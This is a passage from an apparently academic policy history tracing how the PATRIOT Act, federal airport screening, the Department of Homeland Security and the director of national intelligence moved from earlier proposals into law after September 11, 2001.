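Ashcroft testified to the House Judiciary Committee on September 24 and to the Senate Judiciary Committee the next day. Four Republicans on the House committee wrote to their chairman, James Sensenbrenner of Wisconsin, warning against "the impulse to hastily approve wholesale changes" to search and surveillance law. Leahy believed he had reached a deal with the White House on September 30. It included a requirement that prosecutors get a judge's approval before giving intelligence agencies secret evidence from a grand jury, the panel that decides whether to indict someone. Two days later the administration backed out of that requirement.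 Ashcroft then appeared before reporters with Republican senators and complained that Congress was moving too slowly.

### The House committee's bill and its replacement

Sensenbrenner and John Conyers of Michigan, the committee's senior Democrat, introduced their own version on October 2. They named it the PATRIOT Act, for "Provide Appropriate Tools Required to Intercept and Obstruct Terrorism". The committee approved it 36 to 0 the next day, even though its members ranged from Bob Barr, who had led the fight against the 1996 bill, to some of the most liberal Democrats in the House.

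They reached agreement by cutting back what the department wanted. The attorney general would have to charge a detained foreigner or begin deportation within seven days. The committee left out the power to search a property and tell the owner only afterward. Its bill would let people sue the government if officials leaked information from surveillance. Most of the new surveillance powers would expire at the end of 2003.

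Senate leaders introduced their bill on October 4 and sent it to the floor without a committee markup. The U.S. Senate's *Uniting and Strengthening America Act* (2001) lists as sponsors the two party leaders, Tom Daschle and Trent Lott; the senior members of both parties on the Judiciary and Intelligence committees; and Paul Sarbanes, the Banking chairman. The bill had no sunset clause.

Daschle wanted to pass the bill without amendments. Russ Feingold, a Wisconsin Democrat who had held a hearing on its implications for civil liberties, refused to consent. According to the Congressional Record's *Uniting and Strengthening America Act* (2001), he won four hours of general debate on October 11 and 40 minutes for each of four amendments. He pressed three of them to a vote and lost all three, the closest by 83 to 13. One would have limited roving wiretaps to places where the suspect was present.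 Daschle told his colleagues that he objected to reopening the bill at all, whatever the merits of the amendments. The Senate then passed the bill by 96 to 1.

Beryl Howell, a lawyer on Leahy's committee staff who took part in the negotiations, published an insider's account, *Seven Weeks*, in 2004. According to Wong's summary, the leaders of both parties let senators know not to change the bill, and colleagues shunned dissenters for fear that the compromise would collapse. Daschle's argument that night fits this description.

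By the next morning, House leaders had replaced the Judiciary Committee's text with one built on the Senate's. The new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Uniting and Strengthening America Act* (2001), kept the committee's bill number but took the Senate bill's title. Members approved the procedure for debating it by only 214 to 208, then passed the bill by 337 to 79. At least 129 members who opposed the procedure therefore did not vote against the bill. In a letter in History News Network, the law professor complains that most House Democrats did not get a copy until shortly before the vote.

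The committee saved its sunset clause, but in a weaker form. The powers would now last three years, and the president could extend them for two more.

The Judiciary Committee's bill, the most restrained of the three, also supplied half of the final law's name. The Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Congress* argues that the president and Congress promoted the legislation as an expression of patriotism, and that members voted for it because they feared looking disloyal. That fear was probably real, but the acronym was not added late to sell the harshest version. The record citations in *The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001*, a paper from Chicago-Kent College of Law, confirm that it was already on the committee's bill.

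### The money-laundering title

The Justice Department had asked for a few changes to the law on terrorist financing but had not taken up the foreign-bank bills that had stalled before the attacks. Sarbanes took up those bills, and his committee combined the Levin–Grassley bill with the Treasury powers that Jim Leach and John Kerry had sponsored, added new duties for financial firms, and approved the result 21 to 0 on October 4. Phil Gramm, who had refused to take up a similar bill a year earlier, was now in the minority and voted for this one.

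The Senate included the money-laundering provisions in its bill. House leaders left them out of theirs on October 12 and planned to pass them separately, which would have given bank lobbyists another chance to weaken them. Daschle and Sarbanes insisted on a single law. The House passed its own money-laundering bill on October 17 by 412 to 1, and negotiators merged the two versions into Title III of the final act.

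Title III was only loosely related to the attacks. Staff of the 9/11 Commission later found that the hijackers had used ordinary accounts at American banks and wire transfers too small to attract attention, so a ban on shell banks would not have stopped them. But the sponsors could plausibly say that terrorists need money and that the government could not see where it came from, and by October hardly anyone in Congress wanted to argue otherwise.

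### Final votes and the sunset clause

On October 15 a member of Daschle's staff opened a letter containing anthrax. Much of the Capitol complex closed within days, and many staff members lost access to their offices and files. A small group of negotiators took up the remaining differences, without a formal conference committee. Wong reports that Howell attributed this to the administration's fear that the likely conferees would endanger the bill.

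The agreed text reached the House floor on October 23 under suspension of the rules, so nobody could amend it. The House passed it the next day by 357 to 66. The Senate passed it on October 25 by 98 to 1, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 107th Congress > Senate > Vote 313*, with Feingold again the only opponent. Bush signed it on October 26.

The length of the sunset was among the last things the negotiators settled. The administration had wanted no sunset. The House committee had voted for two years, and the full House for three, with a possible extension to five. The negotiators set the expiration date at December 31, 2005, a little over four years away, and did not let the president extend it. The administration gave up fairly little, because investigators got their powers immediately and in full. The sunset also made a yes vote easier for doubtful members to defend, since Congress would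 have to revisit powers it had barely examined.

The sunset covered only part of the law. Sixteen sections of Title II, the surveillance title, would expire unless Congress acted. Delayed-notice searches, the new pen register rules and the detention powers in another title were permanent. The Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* explains that the expiring powers would also remain available for intelligence investigations already under way. The contents list of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107–56* (2001) includes a "4-year congressional review" for the money-laundering title, but those banking rules would stay in force unless Congress passed a resolution to end them.

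The deadline forced a debate, but Congress removed little. It extended the deadline twice, then made 14 of the 16 sections permanent in March 2006. Bush signed the renewal on March 9, along with a companion law that added civil liberties safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005*. Congress set new expiry dates for the other two sections, on roving intelligence wiretaps and business records, renewed them several more times, and let them lapse in March 2020.

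### Where the main provisions came from

The table marks a provision as enacted from an earlier text if Congress used wording from a bill already in circulation, as adapted if it extended or reworked an existing idea, and as new if no known earlier bill contained it.

| Provision | Earlier source | Origin | What bargaining changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 203: sharing wiretap and grand jury evidence with intelligence agencies | Wiretap clause in an early draft of the Kyl–Feinstein bill, 2000 | Adapted; the grand jury part goes further | Prosecutors must notify a court after sharing grand jury evidence; wiretap part expires |
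| Section 206: roving wiretaps in intelligence cases | 1998 test for criminal cases | Adapted | Expires |
| Section 213: delayed notice of searches | Court rulings from the 1980s on; a methamphetamine bill passed by the Senate in 1999 | Adapted | Agents must give notice within a "reasonable period"; limits on seizing property |
| Section 215: business records in intelligence cases | 1998 law on travel, hotel and storage records | Adapted | Investigators still need a court order; expires |
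| Section 216: nationwide pen register orders covering the internet | Schumer–Kyl bill, 2000; September 13 amendment | Enacted from an earlier text | Excludes the contents of messages; FBI must keep records when it installs its own device |
| Section 218: lowering the wall | Prosecutors' complaints from 1995 on | New | Intelligence must be "a significant purpose" of a wiretap, where the administration had asked for "a purpose"; expires |
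| Section 412: detention of foreign terrorism suspects | 1996 procedures for deporting terrorists, as background only | New | Charges or deportation proceedings within seven days; court review |
| Title III: money laundering | Leach bill, 2000; Kerry and Levin–Grassley bills, 2001 | Enacted from earlier texts, with additions | Congress can end it by resolution from October 2004 |

The wording of section 216 is the easiest to trace from bill to bill. The September 13 amendment described what investigators could collect as "dialing, routing, addressing, or signalling information". A draft bill of the U.S. House of Representatives (2001), time-stamped 2:05 p.m. on September 20, used the same new terms, and so did the final act. The idea had come from the Justice Department. CDT (2000), the civil liberties group cited above on the 1996 bills, noted that Schumer and Kyl's bill responded to a proposal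 from the department.

For business records, Congress kept the old procedure but greatly widened its reach. The 1998 law covered much the same four kinds of business as a 1995 Senate bill. Section 215 replaced that list with "any tangible things" from anyone, and no longer required investigators to have specific facts suggesting that the records concerned a foreign agent.

Section 203 allowed criminal investigators to pass wiretap information to intelligence agencies. When Kyl first proposed this in 2000, the Justice Department opposed him. It warned of "significant implications for prosecutions", because intelligence agencies that took part in a case might have to disclose their files to the defense. The sponsors settled for a report on the subject, and the September 13 amendment still provided only for a report. Within a week the department was asking for the power it had opposed. The text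 had existed for more than a year, but the department's view of the risk had changed.

### The administration's bill or a collection of old requests

Wong gives two accounts of the act's origin. Early in his article he calls it "entirely a Bush administration brainchild", which Attorney General Ashcroft conceived and imposed on Congress. Later he concedes that Ashcroft did not invent all the measures and that many were already law or had come from Congress.

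The two views are easier to reconcile if one separates the act's content from the campaign to pass it. Six of the eight entries in the table have an earlier bill or law behind them, several written by senators who were still in office to claim them. Brill's description of the Justice Department's draft also suggests that much of the content predated the attacks. Officials could produce a long bill in a week, without review by other departments, because it consisted largely of requests that prosecutors had been making for years.

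The case for calling the act the administration's law rests mostly on timing and pressure. In Howell's account, as Wong reports it, the administration orchestrated the process from beginning to end, and Ashcroft repeatedly demanded passage without debate or revision, warning of the political consequences if terrorists struck again. Howell saw the negotiations at first hand, but she worked for a senator who helped write the law and then had to defend it, so she had reason to stress how little choice he had. Dinh later denied that the Justice Department had ignored everyone else and wrote that it had listened to a range of critics. The sunset clauses, the money-laundering title and the seven-day limit on detention suggest that it had to listen to at least some of them.

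The administration's clearest original contributions were sections 218 and 412. Section 218 mattered much more, because it removed the legal basis for the wall. Section 412 provoked one of the fiercest arguments of the autumn but then went unused for years. The government instead used older immigration laws to detain hundreds of immigrants after the attacks.

### Who was able to bargain

The people who changed the law had both a text and some control over whether it passed. Leahy had a rival bill and a committee. Sarbanes had the money-laundering bills and a Senate majority leader who would hold out for them. The House Judiciary Committee had a unanimous vote behind its sunset clause, which leaders could shorten or lengthen but could not easily drop. On the government's side, Dinh and his colleagues knew the surveillance statutes far better than most members of Congress.

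Civil liberties groups had the expertise but not the votes. By September 19 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had published a detailed criticism of the September 13 amendment. According to Wong, it repeated the objections from 2000, that web addresses reveal too much and that judges had too little power to refuse requests, and added that judges would be approving surveillance far outside their own districts. EFF could respond within six days because civil liberties groups had already fought over these provisions. CDT had also gathered figures on how often the government used the power. In 1996 the Justice Department's agencies had obtained 4,569 pen register and trap-and-trace orders, and federal agencies used such orders about ten times as often as wiretaps.

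Congress answered the objection about web addresses by excluding the contents of communications, but it did not define where an internet address ends and content begins. Critics who wanted judges to have the power to refuse an order could also point to a finished draft, the Canady bill, which the House Judiciary Committee had approved in 2000. According to a House report, that bill would have required "specific and articulable facts" indicating a crime before a judge issued an order. A year later, the same committee unanimously approved its version of the PATRIOT Act without that requirement.

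## Federal airport screeners, from old option to law in November 2001

Congress built most of the PATRIOT Act from older bills, laws and requests, but on airport screening it passed over the measure that was closest to ready. By early September 2001, officials had approved a final rule from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulated airline security, requiring private screening companies to meet federal standards. Ten weeks later, President Bush signed a law that made the screeners federal employees. Specialists had discussed that option for years, but no agency had worked out how to implement it.

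### Why airlines hired private screeners

Universal screening began as a response to hijackings. In October 1972 four fugitives shot and killed a ticket agent in Houston and took over an airliner. Twelve days later three wanted criminals seized another in Birmingham, Alabama, and held it for more than 29 hours. In December the FAA ordered airlines to inspect all carry-on bags and check every passenger with a metal detector or a search, starting on January 5, 1973. Airlines could use their own employees or hire others to do the screening. Airports had to provide an armed officer at the boarding gate.

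The Senate passed bills in 1972 and February 1973 to create a federal airport security force, but a House committee blocked the first. In *Statement of Under Secretary Egil Krogh, Jr*, Krogh (1973) told a House subcommittee why the Nixon administration opposed the second. He argued that policing an airport was a local job, like policing a bus station, and that a new federal force would set a dangerous precedent. He said some 200 airports boarded fewer than 50 passengers a day and did not need full-time officers. He also argued that passengers should pay for security through their fares, as they already paid for pilots and aircraft maintenance.

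The Senate had in mind law enforcement officers, which is slightly different from having federal employees run the X-ray machines. But the two sides were already arguing over who should protect air travelers and who should pay, and they agreed to make the airlines responsible for screening.

Most airlines hired security companies to do their screening. By 2000, almost 100 companies employed about 18,000 screeners, who checked more than two million people a day. PBS (2001) reported that the contracts frequently went to the lowest bidder. The FAA could fine an airline up to $11,000 if a screener missed a standard test object, but members at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in March 2000 heard that the FAA had no regulations specifically for the companies. An airline that spent more on screening than its competitors would have seen little benefit, because attacks on American flights were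 rare.

### What the auditors found

In FAA tests in 1978, screeners missed 13 percent of the guns and other objects that agents had hidden, which the FAA and the airlines considered "significant and alarming". By 1987 screeners were missing 20 percent. *Aviation Security* (2000), by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), could not include more recent figures because the FAA had started treating them as sensitive. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2001), testimony given ten days after the attacks, said only that detection had kept getting worse in the 1990s, and that screeners did worse still when the tests resembled what a terrorist might try.

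The FAA's measure of progress was misleading. The agency reported that it had almost met its fiscal year 1999 goal for finding dangerous objects in carry-on bags. GAO found that agents had used more of the easy test objects that year and fewer simulated bombs, so the combined detection rate rose even though screeners had become worse at finding both.

The auditors mainly blamed staff turnover. Turnover averaged 126 percent a year at 19 large airports between May 1998 and April 1999, ranging from 37 percent in Honolulu to 416 percent in St. Louis. At one airport, 993 people trained as screeners over about a year, and only 142 of them still worked there at the end. Some companies at 14 of the 19 airports started screeners at $6 an hour or less, and at five airports the starting wage was the legal minimum of $5.15. At one airport, a screener could start at $6.25 an hour, while a fast-food restaurant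 in the same building paid beginners $7.

The auditors also visited Belgium, Canada, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Screeners there generally had better pay and more training, and no country reported turnover much above 50 percent. French screeners had 60 hours of training, while American screeners had 12 hours in the classroom. In a joint test with the FAA, screeners from one of the five countries found more than twice as many objects as American screeners did.

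In 2000, GAO did not recommend that the United States copy these countries. Its staff had no detailed performance data from abroad and could not tell which of the differences mattered. The FAA had also already started several reforms, so GAO urged it to finish those and proposed no change in who did the screening.

Better screeners would not have closed every gap. In 1998 and 1999, investigators for the Transportation Department's inspector general tried to enter secure areas at eight airports. They succeeded in 68 percent of the tests and boarded aircraft 117 times.

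### The certification rule and its rivals

The main reform was to certify screening companies. A company would have to meet FAA standards for training and performance or lose the right to operate. A White House commission led by Vice President Al Gore recommended this in September 1996, two months after the crash of TWA Flight 800, and Congress ordered it a month later.

The FAA asked for comments in March 1997 and withdrew its notice in May 1998. It explained in *Certification of Screening Companies* (Federal Register, 1998) that it first needed a reliable way to measure screeners' performance. It was testing software that put images of guns and bombs on X-ray screens at random and recorded whether the screener noticed. Waiting was sensible, since a performance standard is of little use if nobody can measure performance, but it made the rule depend on a technology that was also delayed.

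According to GAO (1999), the FAA next planned to finish the rule in late 2000. It published a full proposal in January 2000 and postponed the final version to May 2001. At a U.S. Senate hearing that year, a senator who had proposed some of the 1996 requirements complained that "five years is too long to wait." In November 2000 Congress passed another law, directing the FAA to hurry and raising the minimum classroom training to 40 hours.

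The proposal was also weaker than the Gore Commission had wanted. The commission had called for a national system of job grades for screeners and for airlines to choose screening companies based on performance. The consumer group Public Citizen objected in *Three Recent FAA Aviation Security Regulations Failed to Adequately Protect Public* that the FAA had required neither and that airlines could still hire the lowest bidder.

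In the same 1996 law, Congress had asked the FAA whether airports or the federal government should take over the airlines' security duties, and how to arrange the transfer. The FAA's *Study and Report to Congress on Civil Aviation Security Responsibilities and Funding* (1998) found a consensus for continuing to share responsibility, so it proposed no legislation and set out no method for a transfer. GAO, however, later cited the study as evidence that the industry had never agreed on who should be responsible.

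The House aviation subcommittee then asked GAO to compare the options. The auditors surveyed airlines, airports, screening companies and outside experts, all before September 11. They described four choices, based partly on a consultants' report of September 2000:

| Option | Stage reached by September 10, 2001 | Main work remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines keep screening, using certified companies | Two laws passed; final rule approved for publication | Approve companies' security programs and finish installing the test software |
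| Airports take over | Studied several times; no agreement among airlines and airports | A law, a transition plan and an answer to whether airport employees could legally search passengers |
| A government corporation takes over | Described in outline | A law, funding and a transition plan |
| A federal agency takes over | Described in outline | A law, funding and a transition plan |

Most respondents expected performance and accountability to improve under federal control, and most preferred a corporation to an agency because they thought it would be less bureaucratic. This evidence is weak because, in GAO's comparison with the existing system, only nine airline and airport officials rated the agency and only four rated the corporation. GAO's wording suggests that they already favored the options they rated. The 17 who rated certification also expected it to improve performance and accountability,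 with less risk of disruption.

Certification was the closest of the four options to completion, and the other three had no plan. The FAA expected to issue the rule in September 2001, and Route Fifty (2001), a news site for state and local officials, reported that month that the rule would take effect within weeks. Even then, the FAA did not expect to certify the first companies until 2002 or to have the test software at every airport until 2003.

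GAO also left open whether screeners should be federal employees, which Congress would soon fight over. It noted that under any of the four options, the responsible body, even if it was a federal agency, could employ screeners itself or hire a contractor.

### The contest in Congress

On September 27, Bush promised that the federal government would take charge of airport security, including screening. This could mean employing the screeners or supervising the companies that employed them.

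The Senate chose to make airport screeners federal employees. Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, and John McCain, an Arizona Republican, sponsored a bill to create more than 28,000 screening jobs in the Justice Department, put more armed marshals on flights, and strengthen cockpit doors. Many Republicans disliked creating a large new federal workforce, and the argument delayed the bill. But they had seen a Gallup poll in which 77 percent of Americans supported a full federal takeover of baggage screening. York's *The World That Didn't Change—Much* describes how Republican senators looked to the White House for guidance, got almost none, and decided they had nothing to gain by voting no. The Senate passed the bill 100 to 0 on October 11, the same night it passed its version of the PATRIOT Act.

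York may exaggerate the White House's silence. The Los Angeles Times' *Aviation Security Bill Clears U.S. Senate* reported that the administration opposed hiring the screeners and that a spokesman had "serious concerns" about the transition. Still, Bush did not openly back an alternative until just before the House voted.

House Republicans wanted the government to train and supervise screeners but not necessarily to employ them. Their bill let the president decide, according to Government Executive's *House votes against fully federalizing airport security* (2001). The bill also put airport security under the Transportation Department, which made more sense than having the Justice Department run thousands of checkpoints during a terrorism investigation.

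Republicans argued that the most effective screening systems, in Israel and Europe, used private screeners. GAO's findings partly supported them. Security companies often staffed European checkpoints, but they worked for the airport or the government, not for an airline. Of 102 other countries with international airports, only Canada and Bermuda left screening to airlines. The foreign evidence was therefore a better argument for taking screening away from airlines than for either side of the dispute over making screeners federal employees.

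On November 1, James Oberstar, a Minnesota Democrat, offered the Senate's text as a replacement for the House bill. If the House had accepted it, the bill would have gone straight to the president, PBS noted. The House rejected it by 218 to 214, according to Voteview's *107th Congress > House > Vote 419* (2001), so three members could have reversed the result by changing sides. Screeners may not have been the only issue for some members, because Republican leaders had added protection for New York City against lawsuits over the attacks, and Mayor Rudolph Giuliani and Governor George Pataki had written in support of their bill.

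The House then passed the Republican bill 286 to 139, with 69 Democrats voting for it. Abrams (2001) called the outcome "a major victory for the White House" in the Associated Press report *House OKs aviation security bill*.

The victory lasted two weeks. While House and Senate negotiators met, seventeen Republican senators wrote that they had voted for federal screeners despite "strong misgivings". York thinks the letter came too late. The public still supported federal screeners, and Republicans feared what would happen if terrorists attacked another plane while Congress was arguing about who should employ the screeners.

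The largest screening company, Argenbright Security, made their position harder. It had already pleaded guilty to letting untrained employees, some with criminal records, work at checkpoints in Philadelphia. On November 15, the day before the final votes, the Massachusetts state police barred it from working in the state and blamed it for security lapses at Boston's Logan airport, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Congress OKs sweeping air security bill*.

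The negotiators agreed to make screeners federal employees, as the Senate wanted, and to put them in the department the House preferred. A new Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which later moved to the homeland security department, would take over screening within a year. Private companies would still screen passengers at a few airports in a pilot program, under contract to the TSA. After about three years, other airports could ask to go back to private screeners. Passengers would pay a $2.50 security charge on their tickets. The new screeners would earn at least $30,000 a year, about twice the going rate. They also had to be US citizens, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Selected Aviation Security Legislation in the Aftermath of the September 11 Attack* (2001).

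The Senate approved the compromise on November 16. The House passed it later that day by 410 to 9, according to *House Approves Airline Security Package* (Office of Rep. David Dreier, 2001). Bush signed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act on November 19.

Like the PATRIOT Act's sunset clause, the opt-out made it easier for doubters to vote yes, because Republicans could accept federal screeners without conceding that they were permanent. But the federal workforce would not expire automatically, and an airport that wanted private screeners would have to apply for them.

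### Why Congress passed over the nearly finished rule

On September 25, Monte Belger, the FAA's acting deputy administrator, told senators that the certification rule was "now ready to be published" but that the agency had suspended it while it considered what else was needed (Belger 2001, *Statement Of Monte R. Belger*). GAO still called finishing the rule a key step, though it now thought screening might no longer belong with the airlines. It warned that any alternative would take time and suggested trying one at a few airports first.

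The attacks discredited certification as a complete answer. It assumed that airlines should keep hiring the screening companies, and by November 1 neither the Senate bill nor the House bill kept that arrangement. The FAA's delays probably hurt the case for certification too. If the agency had issued the rule in March 1999, as it once planned, supporters might have had some results to show. Instead, they would have had to ask a frightened public to trust the same agency and companies with a reform that was already more than two years late.

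Another, simpler explanation is that Congress had already ordered certification in 1996 and strengthened it in 2000, so legislators had almost nothing left to enact. They could have pressed the FAA to publish its rule, but few voters would have seen that as a response to September 11. A proposal can be too far along to be useful in a policy window if only an agency's work remains.

The plan for federal screeners was undeveloped, but it was fairly easy to write into law. A surveillance law takes effect mostly through its wording, which tells judges and investigators what they may do. For airport screening, Congress could order the government to employ the screeners and leave the TSA to recruit, train and deploy them. Legislators needed a clear instruction and a deadline, and they could put off the problems that had made the option look difficult before the attacks.

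The groups that might have resisted the law also had less reason to. Airlines would be rid of a task that had brought them fines and bad publicity, and the president of their trade association welcomed the law. Screening companies would lose business, but for some that business was not very profitable. In *Aviation security in the United States* (2001), Securitas estimated that the law would affect about $50 million of the roughly $65 million in sales at Globe, its American screening subsidiary. Globe had only been breaking even, so Securitas expected no harm to its overall profitability.

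Parts of the certification proposal survived. The TSA's *Civil Aviation Security Rules* (2002), published in the Federal Register, used some of the proposal's training and testing requirements as temporary standards for new screeners until federal employees could take over. The agency formally dropped the rest as obsolete in another Federal Register notice in November 2002. The House bill had also kept the proposal's central idea of private companies working to federal standards, and it came close to becoming law, getting as far as a conference committee. The attacks made it very hard to leave the airlines in charge, but Congress could still have chosen either federal employees or private companies under federal standards. Public opinion and the Senate's unanimous vote gave supporters of federal employees the advantage.

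### Whether weak screening caused the attacks

Supporters of the Senate bill presented the attacks as proof that existing policy had failed, as Birkland would expect. McCain said the Senate was taking a major step toward "ensuring this kind of thing can never happen again". The link between poor screening and the attacks looked obvious, since nineteen hijackers had passed through airport checkpoints run by badly paid screeners. Two of the four flights had left from Logan, where screener turnover had recently been 207 percent a year.

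The evidence available that autumn was much weaker than this suggests. GAO told the House on September 21 that nobody yet knew which weaknesses had contributed to the attacks. Its figures on missed objects came from tests with guns and simulated bombs, while the hijackers had used knives and box cutters. According to Belger, the FAA banned all cutting instruments from carry-on bags only after the attacks. A screener who followed the earlier rules perfectly could therefore have let at least some of the blades through, whether employed by the government or a private company.

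The government had also prepared for a different kind of attack. Officials were worried about bombs, so the computer system that picked out risky passengers directed extra screening mainly at their checked luggage. Belger called hijackers who used planes as weapons "a new phenomenon" that had overturned the assumptions behind aviation security.

Better screening might still have stopped the attacks, because more alert screeners could have noticed something suspicious or made the plotters less confident of getting through. But the case for replacing the screeners rested on two decades of poor test results, which would have justified reform without the attacks. The attacks made reform urgent, though they did not show that screeners should be federal employees.

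Stronger cockpit doors matched the hijackers' method more closely than federal screeners did. Both bills included them, and 96 percent of Americans in the Gallup poll favored them, compared with 77 percent for federal screeners. Birkland (2004), in *The World Changed Today*, concluded that policy change after September 11 relied largely on existing ideas, but found some innovation in cockpit security.

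## Proposals that needed a second opening, 2002 to 2005

By September 11, 2001, a plan to merge the government's main border and disaster agencies already had a supporting commission report, a bill in the House and an implementation schedule. It was much further along than the plan for federal airport screeners, yet it became law only fourteen months after the attacks. Congress did not create a director of national intelligence, an idea from 1971, until December 2004. In May 2005 it passed the REAL ID Act, which set federal standards for driver's licenses, several years after repealing an earlier attempt to set them.

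### A homeland security department

In January 2001, *Road Map for National Security* warned that a direct attack on American soil was likely within 25 years and that the government had no coherent structure to deal with one. The report came from the U.S. Commission on National Security/21st Century, known as the Hart–Rudman Commission after its chairmen, former senators Gary Hart, a Colorado Democrat, and Warren Rudman, a New Hampshire Republican. The commission proposed a National Homeland Security Agency built around the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which responds to disasters. The new agency would also include the Coast Guard, the Customs Service and the Border Patrol, which were then in three different departments.

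Mac Thornberry, a Texas Republican, introduced the plan in the House on March 21 as a 12-page bill. "I just borrowed their proposal," he said later, in Government Executive's *Rep. Mac Thornberry* (2004). A House subcommittee held a hearing in April on it and two other bills on the government's defenses against terrorism. According to ProPublica's *H.R.1158*, the hearing was the last major action on Thornberry's bill.

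The U.S. Commission on National Security/21st Century had meanwhile published an addendum with draft legislation, draft executive orders and a timetable. A task force would send Congress a detailed reorganization plan within six months of its first meeting, and the agency would be fully operational about a year after the president signed the order creating it. The commission also predicted opposition, because at least six congressional committees oversaw the agencies concerned and many of their members were influential enough to block a transfer that would reduce their power.

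Immediately after the attacks, Thornberry presented his bill as part of the answer, in a statement printed in Clarendon Live's *Thornberry condemns terrorist attack on US* (2001). But President Bush was the main obstacle that autumn. *Homeland Security* (Relyea, 2002) recounts that Bush told Congress on September 20 that he was creating an Office of Homeland Security inside the White House, and established it by executive order on October 8. Pennsylvania governor Tom Ridge headed the office. The White House argued that Ridge had all the authority he needed because he saw the president several times a day. According to the Wilson Center, budget director Mitch Daniels said that if Ridge had to answer to Congress, the war on terrorism would be run "by a committee of 535 people".

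There was a serious case for the office. Richard Clarke, who had coordinated counterterrorism in the White House, thought a well-led office could get the agencies to work together, while a merger would leave the country less able to protect itself for years. Perrow (2006), in *The Disaster after 9/11*, agrees that the office was the more promising option but argues that Bush never put much effort into it. Ridge soon complained that he had to clear everything with the White House chief of staff. But the office gave Bush a visible response that needed no vote, and for eight months he did not have to accept a department.

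Joseph Lieberman, who now chaired the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee, kept pressing for a homeland security department. As support grew in Congress, five White House staff members secretly began designing one in the president's emergency operations center. Bush announced the plan on June 6, 2002. Ridge later testified for it at a Senate hearing where Hart and Rudman also appeared, and the printed record includes extracts from their report next to the president's bill.

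Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006), in *Crisis Bureaucracy*, argue that Bush reversed himself partly to avoid losing a major legislative fight. More contentiously, they claim that he favored a huge department because it would weaken regulation he disliked. An agency with new security duties and no extra money would have to neglect older work, such as the Coast Guard's environmental duties. Their evidence is Bush's promise that the merger would cost nothing extra, and the White House's willingness to consider adding the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They concede that they cannot show how far officials planned this. The promise also has a simpler explanation, since many Republicans disliked the idea of a large new bureaucracy. Fear of defeat is enough to explain the reversal, though it doesn't explain the size of the department.

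The biggest change to the text was the size of the reorganization. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Homeland Security Agency Act* (2001), Thornberry's bill, would have moved eight existing bodies. The final law moved 22, including an animal disease laboratory, with about 170,000 employees in total. The commission had suggested leaving behind some unrelated duties, such as boating safety, but the new department also became responsible for marine ecosystems and refugee admissions.

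The White House also added its own proposal. Administrations since Ronald Reagan's had tried and failed to get Congress to loosen the civil service rules on hiring, pay and dismissal. *Civil Service Reform as National Security* (Brook and King, 2007) calls this a "policy-in-waiting". The president's bill contained a 68-word clause that let the new department write its own personnel rules "notwithstanding" the existing ones. Richard Falkenrath, who helped design the department, admitted that the drafters did not know what they were setting aside, which turned out to include protections for whistleblowers.

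The House passed its version by 295 to 132 on July 26. In the Senate, the personnel clause held up the bill. Federal employees' unions fought to keep their bargaining rights, and senators debated the bill on 12 days in September without reaching a vote. Administration officials told Brook and King that they had offered concessions. A union lobbyist said her side had been willing to give up almost anything, but the administration preferred to have an election issue. Republicans used the dispute against Democratic senators Max Cleland of Georgia and Jean Carnahan of Missouri. Both lost in November, and Republicans won back the Senate. Within weeks, Congress passed the bill with broad new personnel powers, and Bush signed it on November 25, 2002.

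### A national intelligence director

The National Security Act of 1947 gave the Director of Central Intelligence two jobs, running the CIA and overseeing all the other intelligence agencies, but little power to do the second. Most of the money was in the Pentagon's budget, and the other agencies could ignore him. Van Hook, in an official history written for the director's office, counts about twenty commissions and panels that studied the agencies between 1947 and 2004. One of them called for a "director of national intelligence" in 1971.

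In the autumn of 2001 the idea was thirty years old, but Congress had no agreed text to enact. Bush had ordered a review of the intelligence agencies that May. After the attacks, half the reviewers returned to their regular work. The others, led by the former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft, finished a report in February 2002, but George Tenet, who held both jobs, never officially received it. A powerful director would also have taken authority from the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, just as the country was going to war. Officials and legislators focused on homeland security and then on Iraq.

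In November 2002, Congress created the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States, usually called the 9/11 Commission. Its chairman was Thomas Kean, a former Republican governor of New Jersey. The vice chairman, Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman from Indiana, had also served on the Hart–Rudman Commission. The commission's televised hearings in March 2004 began less than two weeks after terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid. In April, Jane Harman of California, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, introduced a bill for a national intelligence director. The bill made little progress, but she discussed it at length with Kean and Hamilton while the commission was drafting its recommendations. The direction of softening up was therefore unusual, because a stalled bill contributed to a report that could revive it.

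The commission published its report on July 22, 2004, and it immediately became a bestseller. John Kerry, the Democratic candidate for president, endorsed every recommendation the same day. Bush endorsed creating a national intelligence director on August 2, which surprised the acting head of the CIA. George Tenet, an influential opponent of splitting his job as director of central intelligence, had retired shortly before the report came out. Some of Bush's cabinet still had doubts, including the attorney general, who had demanded three years earlier that Congress pass a surveillance law within days. He compared reform in wartime to "surgery while galloping on a horse".

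On August 27 Bush signed four executive orders, one of which strengthened the existing director's powers. He had responded in the same way in 2001 with the Office of Homeland Security, but this time the response did not relieve the pressure for a law. The commission's members told senators that the orders were not enough, and much of Congress agreed. Anyone could check the president's response against the commission's published list of 41 recommendations. *The 9/11 Commission Report Implementation Act of 2004*, a guide to one of the bills, set out the legislative provisions for each recommendation.

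The commissioners kept lobbying after their official work ended. Kean and Hamilton were the first witnesses at the Senate's hearings and publicly praised its bill. Former commission staff helped the committees. Relatives of people killed in the attacks pressed Congress and the White House, and accused House Republicans of obstruction. On the day the Senate gave the bill final approval, its Republican sponsor, Susan Collins of Maine, credited the commission and the families as well as the president, according to the Congressional Record (2004).

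Senate leaders expected the intelligence and armed services committees to fight over the bill, so they gave it to the Governmental Affairs Committee, which had handled homeland security two years earlier. The Senate passed its version 96 to 2 on October 6. Two days later the House passed its own bill, which was almost twice as long, left more authority with the Pentagon and included new powers to deport immigrants.

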